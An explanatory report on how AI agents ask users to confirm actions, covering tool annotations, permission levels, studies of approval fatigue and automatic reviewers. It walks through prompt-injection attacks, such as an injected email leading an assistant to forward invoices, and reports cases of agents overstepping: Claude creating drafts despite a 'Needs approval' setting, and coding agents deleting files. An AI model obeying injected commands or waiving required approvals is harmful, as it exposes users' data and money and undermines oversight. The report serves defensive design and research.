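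| Annotation | What it declares | Value if the developer omits it | OpenAI's rule for plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | True for retrieval, calculation and previews; false for sending, uploading, saving or queuing anything |
| destructiveHint | A change may be destructive and not merely add something | True | True for deleting, overwriting, cancelling, revoking access, and sends or payments that no one can reverse |
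| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | No explicit value required |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties | True | True for web search and arbitrary destinations; may be false for one private account or workspace |

A platform that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Many servers have no annotations, and platforms differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

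Under OpenAI's definitions, a developer may not set destructiveHint to false merely because the user can undo the action, and a web search counts as open-world even though it only reads data. A tool that forwards email to any address should therefore be labelled as open-world, potentially destructive and not read-only.

Anthropic also requires tools in its directory to be labelled as read-only or destructive. It rejects any tool that mixes reading and writing, because a tool that could either fetch or delete a record, depending on its input, could not be labelled accurately. Claude can then run read-only tools without asking and require approval for destructive ones, although user, organisation and conversation settings also affect whether it asks.

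### Why a developer's label cannot justify skipping a prompt

When the designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) debated tool annotations, such as "read-only" and "destructive" labels, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a platform could use a flag it knew it could not trust. A platform can safely let an untrusted label add a confirmation prompt, but not remove one. If an unknown developer labels a harmless tool as destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt. But if the developer labels a tool that deletes files as read-only and the platform skips the prompt, the tool can delete files without the user's confirmation. MCP requires platforms to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

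Trust might come from a contract, a review of the tool's code, or the same company running both the assistant and the server. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that most platforms make no such distinctions and treat installing a tool as a sign of trust. Installation is weak evidence that a tool is trustworthy, because users have usually seen its name and description but not its code.

Even an accurate label doesn't show where a request came from. A mail tool has the same annotations whether the user or a stranger's email prompted the call. Each label also describes only one tool, so the labels miss dangerous combinations of tools. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, which could let a platform detect that an assistant had read untrusted content and require more approvals for the rest of the session.

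OpenAI's guidelines accordingly state that annotations "do not grant permission or replace" authentication, authorisation, input checks, or human confirmation for irreversible operations. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* adds that they do not replace confirmation in the developer's own server. OpenAI uses the developer's labels to choose which confirmation prompts it shows, but still expects the developer to ask the user to confirm consequential changes. The user may therefore have to approve the same payment twice if both ask for confirmation, or may see no prompt at all if each relies on the other.

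At the "Allow low-risk actions" level, OpenAI makes the final decision about which actions are low-risk. It considers the app's capabilities, the permissions on the connected account, the employer's policies and its own safety protections. Its examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, creating or deleting a file, changing a sharing setting, making a purchase and disclosing sensitive personal information. The same help page does not list low-risk actions, so a user who selects that level cannot know in advance exactly which changes ChatGPT will make without asking for confirmation.

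### An injected request to forward invoices

Suppose a user has connected a mail account to ChatGPT and asks for a summary of the day's messages. One message contains an injected command to search the mailbox for invoices and forward them to an outside address. The model makes one call to read the new mail. If it obeys the injected command, it makes two more that the user did not want, one to search for invoices and one to forward them.

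| ChatGPT's permission level | Read new mail | Search for invoices | Forward them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Runs, if ChatGPT rates it low-risk | Runs, if ChatGPT rates it low-risk | Should ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Under the "Always ask" setting, the user sees three prompts and can stop the attack at any of them. The first is for reading the mailbox, which the user requested. The second is for searching the same mailbox again, so the user has little reason to object. The third is the most useful because it is for forwarding an invoice to an unfamiliar recipient, which does not fit a request for a summary.

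Under "Allow read actions", only that last prompt still appears. If the user refuses it, the invoices are not emailed, but their contents are already in the model's context.

Under "Allow low-risk actions", what ChatGPT does depends on how OpenAI classifies the action. OpenAI lists sending an email as an example of an action that "may" require confirmation, so ChatGPT should ask or refuse. That "may" is a weaker commitment than the rule for GPT Actions, where a value of true always produces a confirmation prompt.

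Under "Allow all actions", the assistant sends the invoices without asking for confirmation. A separate safety check might still block the call, and turning off sending in the administrator settings would prevent the theft at every permission level.

A task can start while the user is away. ChatGPT can run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so an attacker's email can start one. If an action then needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. The confirmation prompt may appear hours later, when the user no longer has the original request in mind.

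### What the user sees

The model, the tool developer or the platform can write the text of the confirmation prompt. If the model writes it, an injected command that has misled the model about what to do can also affect how it describes the tool call. The user may then approve a description that doesn't match the call.

On some platforms, developers write the confirmation text. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the developer can supply the question shown in the prompt; otherwise, Copilot uses the developer's description of the function. MCP's elicitation feature lets a developer's server request information from the user before it completes a call. Kodathala and colleagues found that MCP's software kit passed the server's text to the platform unchanged and did not tie the user's answer to a particular effect. MCP directs developers to use a separate web page for sensitive questions.

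The platform can use ordinary code to build the confirmation prompt from the tool call. The call contains the tool's name and every input, such as the recipients of an email or the amount of a payment. The Model Context Protocol advises platforms to show users these inputs before sending the call. The prompt can still be hard to read, but neither the model nor the attacker chooses which details to leave out.

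### Whether the approval covers only the action shown

An accurate confirmation prompt is of little use if the user's approval can authorise a different action. European payment rules address the same problem in online banking by requiring that the code a customer enters for a payment be linked to the amount and payee the customer sees. Changing either makes the code invalid.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up that applies this principle to every input of a tool call. It runs on a separate computer, which the agent cannot control, and handles a call as follows:

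1. The system converts the proposed call into a standard form, Δ, which records the tool, the kind of effect, every input and every recipient, account or web address. The agent's explanation is not part of it.
2. It computes h = H(Δ), where H is a function that produces a short digital fingerprint. A change to any input changes the fingerprint.
3. It draws an approval card from Δ and sends it to the user's phone. All recipients appear in the title, and the agent's explanation sits in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.
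4. If the user approves, the phone signs the fingerprint together with an identifier for that one approval.
5. The system runs the call it stored in the first step. If the agent resubmits the call with different inputs, the fingerprints do not match and nothing runs.

The researchers also wrote a formal model of the system and used a theorem prover to show that an approved call cannot be swapped for another or run twice. The guarantee that a person really approved the action depends on several assumptions. One, which the proof cannot ensure, is that the user decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation.

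They then tested the two ideas separately. Attacks that altered the call after approval or reused the approval succeeded every time when the approval was not tied to a particular call, but never against Agent Step-Up. This result follows almost directly from the design, and it is the more dependable of the two because it doesn't require the user to notice anything.

The test of confirmation text written by the platform used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and messaging tasks with injected commands. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack, the agent requested the attacker's action but described it as the user's. A simulated user who compared the screen with the original task let 54 percent of attacks through when the agent wrote the text and 3 percent when the platform wrote it. A simulated user who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible let 54 percent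 through even with the platform's text, but only 5 percent when the explanation was removed. These results favour leaving the agent's text off the confirmation prompt.

Showing only part of the call can also let more attacks through. A simulated user who sometimes overlooked details let 20 percent of attacks through when the card gave just the payee and the amount, compared with 6 percent for the full card.

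Kodathala and colleagues also asked 15 language models to play the approver, because some platforms now use automatic reviewers in place of people. The models refused 30 percent of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98 percent when they read the card. In one case, all 15 approved an email when they read the description but refused it when they read the card, which listed a recipient the user had not requested. The card also led them to refuse 16 percent of harmless requests. Most of those refusals cited placeholder text in the researchers' test messages, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2 percent.

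The experiments used simulated users, who overlooked details at rates the researchers assumed. The results therefore show how much information each design gives an attentive approver, but they don't measure how often real users catch a dangerous action. Asking for approval on a phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer. However, none of the experiments included tampering with that computer's display, which is the danger a second device is meant to address.

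Existing products vary in how strictly they limit an approval to the action that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software kits and similar systems that companies use to build agents. They could measure this in eight approval mechanisms, of which three passed, one passed partly and four let another party change the action after it was approved. OpenAI's kit passed and Google's passed partly. Microsoft's published approval design did well in a separate test. It fingerprints the whole action, uses each approval once and does not accept a language model's output as a human's approval. Google's payment protocol also rejected every attempt to apply a signed approval to a different payment. The researchers did not test ChatGPT or Claude.

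The platform is mainly responsible for these two stages, since it displays the prompt and sends the call. A tool developer can help by giving inputs clear names and types, so the platform can display "recipient" and "amount" where it might otherwise show a block of code.

### Whether the platform remembers the answer

A confirmation prompt in ChatGPT may offer options besides "Allow" and "Deny". The user can sometimes approve the current action and all future low-risk actions on the same account, or choose "Always allow", which lets supported actions run without further prompts. OpenAI offers "Always allow" only for eligible personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected. The option is not available to members of company workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

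Someone who clicks "Always allow" while sending a birthday message has seen one recipient and one text, but the permission also covers later messages they have not seen. It would cover a message triggered by an injected command a month later, so the invoice example may then end as it does at "Allow all actions". Claude's browser extension similarly lets users allow a single action or all actions on a website. In Claude Science, a version of Claude for researchers, "Skip approvals" removes the prompt for every tool on a connector.

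Agent Step-Up has a narrower alternative. A user can tick "allow similar", and the system fixes every input at its approved value except a few that may vary within a limit, such as an amount up to a maximum. The recipient, the account and the web address can never vary. Each permission applies to one tool in one session and expires after a set time or number of uses. For a simulated user who sometimes overlooked details, this cut the success rate of attempts to reach a new recipient from 20 percent to zero. For one who approved 30 percent of requests without reading them, the success rate rose from 30 to 70 percent, because one careless click approved several later actions.

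Remembering answers has the legitimate purpose of reducing the number of prompts. Kodathala and colleagues simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt in a session. Attacks succeeded in 62 percent of sessions when the system never asked, 35 percent when it asked about everything, and 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successes under the last policy came from actions it allowed without a prompt. The ranking of the policies changed when the researchers varied the assumed rate of fatigue, so the figures do not establish which policy is best, but they illustrate that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions.

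### How commercial assistants compare with research designs

A setting may also work differently than its label suggests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, then describes trying five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026.

The 21 proposals were assessed for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. Each had at least one, but none had all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial products allowed this.

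The commercial products, by contrast, tended either to ask the user constantly or to let a language model decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance, though the permission levels OpenAI now documents allow it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

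Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the setting for creating drafts was "Needs approval". A log entry for the call listed it as requiring no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. Anthropic's guide to connectors now refers users to instructions for making Claude always ask before it uses a given tool.

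A draft does little harm, and the user in that test had asked for an email. But if a model infers consent from a conversation, a command injected into that conversation might affect the inference. A confirmation prompt is not mandatory if the model can waive it, and a user cannot tell from the words "Needs approval" whether it can. Michael and Roesner could observe only the products' behaviour, because the companies do not publish the code that applies these settings.

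### What a prompt on write actions does not cover

Most of these settings let an assistant read without asking, or let the user turn off prompts for reading. But reading can also send information out. To search the web, an assistant has to send a query, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web searches. To look up a house or a flight, an assistant sends the request to another company's server. An attacker can inject a command to include private information in such a request. The tool is still correctly labeled read-only, because it changes nothing, so no prompt appears under the "Allow read actions" setting.

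Kodathala and colleagues excluded leaks through permitted reads from the attacks that their system should prevent. Still, the 3 percent of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against the platform-drawn card used only actions that the policy allowed without confirmation, such as fetching a web page. Better wording on the card could not have stopped these attacks, because the user never saw a card.

A platform could also ask users to confirm reads. Copilot's default comes close to this, because it asks before sending data to a plugin for any purpose. But an assistant may make dozens of reads to answer one question, and users who have to approve each one are likely to choose "always allow" where the platform offers it.

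Confirmation prompts do not catch false answers, because the assistant can answer without asking for confirmation. In OpenAI's apartment example, the assistant only had to read and reply. In the invoice example, an injected command could likewise make the assistant falsely report that a supplier has changed its bank account. The user might then open a banking app and pay the attacker. The bank would correctly show the amount and payee and ask for confirmation, but the user would approve the payment because they believed the assistant's answer.

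## What confirmation prompts prevent in practice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often real people, rather than simulated users, refused a dangerous action. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, a separate model that Anthropic runs allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

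### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

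The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

This decline fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention when people have to approve many mostly harmless actions. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue also explains only part of the result, because about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

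Anthropic also found that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0 percent and the testers alone stopped 13.6 percent, so adding a person to auto mode raised the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points.

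The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the reviewer had missed. They stopped six of those 116 commands, whereas their overall refusal rate of 13.6 percent would have stopped about 16. The commands that got past the model were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

The same figures are evidence against having the reviewer flag suspicious commands and letting the user decide. If Claude Code had asked the testers about all 937 commands that auto mode blocked and followed their answers, 800 would have run, unless a warning from the reviewer had changed those answers.

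Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also had little at stake, because the code was not theirs. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes how artificial settings affected earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one 2007 study, 53 percent of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did so. People whose own files were at risk might likewise refuse more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands.

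The swapped command may also have been easier to spot than a real attack. It had no connection to the work around it, so an attentive tester had a good chance of finding it odd. An attacker can make an injected command resemble the next step of the user's task.

Shell commands are also hard to read, and the testers saw a lot of them. The experiment did not include prompts to send email, or a plainly worded, once-a-week prompt to confirm that the assistant is about to pay $900 to a new recipient. Its results are strong evidence about frequent, technical prompts, but much weaker evidence about rare, well-explained ones.

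### What people do with prompts in real work

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reported 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of them. The rate is worrying only alongside the result of the controlled test, where people approved nearly as large a share of the commands they should have refused.

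People respond differently when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39 percent of plans. A plan appears before the work starts and describes it at a level where users can compare it with what they wanted. Many of those rejections probably concern taste or technical judgement rather than security, but they show that the same users will read and disagree when they care about the question. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing an entire approach. If a user refuses only a single command, the agent may try to reach the same end with another.

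Many users have also turned off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent had at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules covered a program such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they allowed nearly everything.

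Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 percent of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

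That comparison covers real work with real consequences, but Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they would shift if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in one mode than in the other. The gap is consistent with the controlled test but cannot replace it.

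Public reports of accidents point to the same two weaknesses: people switch prompts off or cannot interpret them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. They counted inadequate user review as a cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action (some reports had both problems). Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290, so most of this evidence concerns agents that made mistakes without an attacker.

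One report described a confirmation prompt for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation. Approving the command allows any code in the setup file to run, and the prompt showed none of that code. In another report, a user turned off delete protection in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

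These reports show that a confirmation prompt can appear without giving the user any useful information for judging the command. We can't tell from them how often prompts succeed, because a user who refuses a bad command has no accident to report.

### Prompts about email, money and private data

People do better when the prompt describes an everyday action in plain words. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. The tasks required 11 of these. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt stated the data, recipient or amount involved.

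The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1 percent of the required ones. About a third approved each of these actions: reading private messages, reading bank transactions, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and buying the lounge pass. A public post saying that the user was travelling was approved by 21 percent, and a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight by 88 percent.

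A refusal rate of 59.6 percent is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test, but the two figures measure different things. The unrequested actions in Yan's study came from an overly proactive assistant, with no attacker involved, and a participant who approved the phone call may have wanted it. Seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, so participants saw one every few prompts. Someone whose assistant takes a wrong action once in several thousand has much less reason to stay alert. Participants also weren't risking their own money or messages.

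Another 44 participants saw fewer prompts because a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants still approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions, so leaving the decision to them lost nearly half of the benefit of the model's review.

The remaining 35 participants wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, and overall they blocked only about 40 percent. Yan could not determine why this group approved more. All three groups reported a similar, high sense of control. A user who selects "Always ask" in an assistant's settings may therefore feel protected when they are not.

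*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest test to prompt injection. In one scenario, a user tells an assistant to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A supplier's note contains an injected command, and the assistant copies the full invoice rows into the file for the auditor. It then asks for permission to send the file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the confirmation prompt looks wrong.

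Each of 80 volunteers judged six harmful and six harmless requests using one of four prompt designs, with each design offering more help than the last.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
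| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, the last design showed the user that the attachment contained material from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user then had to compare this with the original restriction. Participants approved fewer than half as many harmful requests with this design as with the short description, but they took twice as long and refused slightly more harmless requests.

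Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. The benefit of the final step, going from a log to a stated consequence, is less certain. After adjustment, this step reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference in cases that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where participants approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either design.

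Half of the requests in this study were harmful, an even higher proportion than in Yan's. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a confirmation prompt should contain than of how many attacks it would stop in ordinary use.

A confirmation prompt also depends on users being suspicious of the assistant, and few are. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with compromised assistants in nine realistic scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a résumé skewed the assistant's hiring advice. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed an attack. Warnings often increased participants' trust in the assistant, apparently because they made it seem open about its limits. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and gave the user a quick way to check the assistant's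 claims.

### What browser and phone warnings achieved

Most Firefox and Chrome users heeded warnings about malicious software and phishing, where a fake site tries to steal a password, in a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt. Security researchers often assume that people ignore warnings. The study used records of more than 25 million warnings that the two browsers had shown to real users. Users clicked through 7.2 percent of Firefox's malicious software warnings and 9.1 percent of its phishing warnings. In Chrome, the rates were 23.2 and 18.0 percent.

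SSL certificate warnings tell the user that the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. Users clicked through 33.0 percent of them in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome.

False alarms probably explain much of the difference between the kinds of warning. The list behind the malware and phishing warnings was almost always right, and a user who left the page usually lost little. Certificate warnings, however, often appear because a website's owner has made a mistake. Chrome also repeated the certificate warning at every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted a site. Seeing fewer repeats may have kept Firefox users more attentive, but it also changed what the percentages counted. Extra clicks did not seem to help. Chrome users passed malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one.

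An assistant's confirmation prompt is more like the certificate warning than the malware warning. It appears because an action is of a certain type, such as sending or deleting, and the user wanted nearly all such actions. A platform could make its prompts more like the malware warning by interrupting only when it has a specific reason for suspicion. When a browser is certain of an attack, it shows an error page that the user cannot bypass. About 20 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings were of this kind.

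Permission prompts on early Android phones worked less well than browser warnings. Before each installation, the phone listed the app's permissions, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42 percent did not know the permissions existed. Only 3 percent of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

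One in five laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that these people could protect others by writing reviews. Reviews could help with a tool that asks for too much access, since every user sees the same request. They are little help against an injected command, which may arrive in one person's mailbox and produce a prompt that no one else sees.

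### Whether human approval is indispensable

In May 2026, Wang, Li and Tian argued in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no agent can be secure without human participation. Their survey found some form of run-time approval in 15 of 21 agent products. Sixteen products let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open, and 14 let them write rules. None of the 21 used a model to check each action against the user's intention, although researchers had proposed several ways to do it.

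They gave five reasons why people must stay involved:

- Users' requests are too imprecise for a model to judge every action against them.
- Some of the necessary facts, such as how much risk the user will accept, are not in the request at all, so even a perfect model could not find them there.
- An attacker who can fool the agent's model may be able to fool the model that reviews it.
- A direct statement of what the user allows is more reliable than a model's inference.
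- Companies that built their products independently had all kept people involved.

Wang and colleagues wrote that frequent approval requests turn users into "OK-button machines" and called for fewer and better requests. As an example, they said that users click through more than 90 percent of SSL warnings, well above either rate that Akhawe and Felt measured. They answered the objection that human review cannot scale by pointing out that researchers had improved SSL warnings by redesigning them.

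The argument from industry practice was soon out of date. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. In auto mode, a model checks whether an action matches the user's intention, a function that Wang and colleagues had found in none of the 21 products. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a mode in which a model reviews actions.

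One attack could still fool both models, but Anthropic reduces this risk by withholding the text of web pages and other tool results from the model that judges each action. The rules written by Yan's participants also weaken the claim that direct statements are more reliable, since most of them only postponed the decision.

The evidence best supports the argument from missing information. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not said whether Claude may overwrite the code's history. Only the user knows, so even a more capable reviewer would have to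 guess or ask.

People are therefore needed to say what they want, but that doesn't mean they must approve each action. Auto mode relies on the user's messages and rules, and it returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its earlier post, the company acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The controlled test suggests that such people are rare, but an employer can choose who reviews a payment run or a database change and give that person time to do it.

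### When a mandatory prompt earns its cost

A prompt takes the user's time whether or not the action is harmful. Leaving aside the cost of wrongly refused actions, it is worth having if

q × c × L > t

Here q is the probability that the action is harmful, and c is the share of harmful actions that the confirmation prompt stops and nothing else would have stopped. L is the loss from a harmful action, and t is the value of the time the user spends answering the prompt.

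Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the user's time is worth $40 an hour. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they had to make all 18, which would cost 9 cents per decision. With Hossain and colleagues' fullest display, a decision took 33 seconds, or 37 cents. The table combines these times with the catch rates above to show the smallest loss that would justify a prompt.

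| Type of prompt | Harmful actions that only the prompt stops | Smallest loss that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no automatic reviewer | 13.6% | About $6,500 |
| Ordinary prompt after an automatic reviewer | 0.6% | About $154,000 |
| Prompt that shows the consequence, no automatic reviewer | 75.8% | About $4,900 |
| Prompt that shows the consequence, after an automatic reviewer | 8.4% | About $44,000 |

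The figures come from different tasks and people, so only their relative sizes are informative. The last row also assumes that people would catch the harmful requests the reviewer misses as often as they catch others, which the overlap Anthropic reported gives reason to doubt. Still, an ordinary prompt loses most of its value once a good automatic reviewer is in place, and a better display recovers part of that value.

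The value of a prompt depends as much on the probability of harm as on what the prompt displays. If the assistant has just read a stranger's email and now proposes to send files to a new address, the chance of an attack might be one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. Every threshold in the table then falls by a factor of 100, and even the last type of prompt is worthwhile if the potential loss is at least about $440. Each prompt is therefore far more useful on a platform that asks at such moments than on one that asks before every change.

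Confirmation prompts should also be reserved for actions whose harm is hard to reverse. Yan suggests that a reversible action could go ahead after a short countdown, with a chance to cancel or undo it. The user then doesn't have to do anything when the action is harmless. A bank transfer or a leaked password can't be undone this way, so the platform has to ask first or refuse.

Even a rare prompt about an irreversible action fails if the user cannot see the harm in the action. Showing the exact recipient and amount helps when the attack changes one of them. When the attack has altered the contents of an attachment, the prompt also has to show where those contents came from and what the user originally asked for. If the platform can tell from these facts that the action breaks the user's own restriction, it should block the action rather than ask, because many people would approve it. The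 platform should ask when the answer depends on something only the user knows.

Platforms should also be careful about what they infer from users' answers to confirmation prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a settled preference. A platform that stops asking because someone has clicked "allow" 20 times may be treating inattention as standing permission.

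### After the user has clicked "allow"

The user often bears the loss first, because the money leaves the user's account or the files disappear from the user's disk. Zhong and colleagues studied accidents and demonstrated attacks. Of those where they could determine whether recovery was possible, 40 percent involved a loss that no one could fully reverse, and another 29 percent took the user substantial effort to repair. Whether clicking to confirm also makes the user legally responsible is a separate question. How well the click shows that the user understood and wanted the action depends heavily on the prompt.

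Comparing how often people approve harmful and harmless actions gives an estimate of how much evidence an approval provides that an action is harmless. Suppose the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 1,000 before the user answers. People approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of prompts in general. An approval then lowers the odds only to about 1 to 1,100, so it provides almost no evidence. With Hossain and colleagues' fullest display, people approved 24.2 percent of harmful requests and 85.8 percent of harmless ones, so an approval provides some evidence, lowering the odds to about 1 to 3,500.

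The platform decides what a confirmation prompt shows and how many prompts come before it, and it can measure how often people approve without reading. If it knows that users will approve nearly anything at a certain point, a prompt there shifts the blame to them without preventing much harm. Varian found the same problem where one party can act first and leave the work to another. In such cases, the platform should remain responsible for preventing the harm, even if the user approved the action.

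A user can fairly bear more responsibility for approving a payment if prompts are rare and the prompt showed the payee and amount and left time to check them. An employer that turned prompts off for its staff can also fairly bear more responsibility, since it made that choice in advance and could have asked its security team first.

The tool developer usually cannot tell whether the user read the confirmation prompt, so the tool has to enforce the developer's limits even when the platform reports that the user agreed.

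## What the platform can do without asking the user

A platform can try to stop injected commands without involving the user. It can train the model to ignore them, scan incoming text for them, review the assistant's actions, check outgoing data, limit what untrusted text can influence, and deny the assistant access to accounts it does not need. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that training and scanning offer no hard guarantee, because both rely on what a model has learned. Rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model can provide a hard guarantee, but they prevent the assistant from completing some tasks.

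### Training the model to rank its instructions

Training teaches the model to prioritize text by its role tag, so that the user's request ranks above a tool's output. The model then produces a reply or a proposed tool call, and the platform cannot tell from the call whether the model followed this ranking.

Newer models resist injected commands better than older ones. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against the newer Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of attacks typed directly into the chat. It failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content, as injected commands do, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent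 Risks* (2026).

Training against familiar attacks does not teach a model to judge a plausible claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, generated 4,200 pairs of business emails for an assistant that could send mail. Both emails in a pair made a routine request, but one also claimed authority, for instance by stating that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing. The open model Llama 3.3 still replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed authority. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, replied to 88.2 percent.

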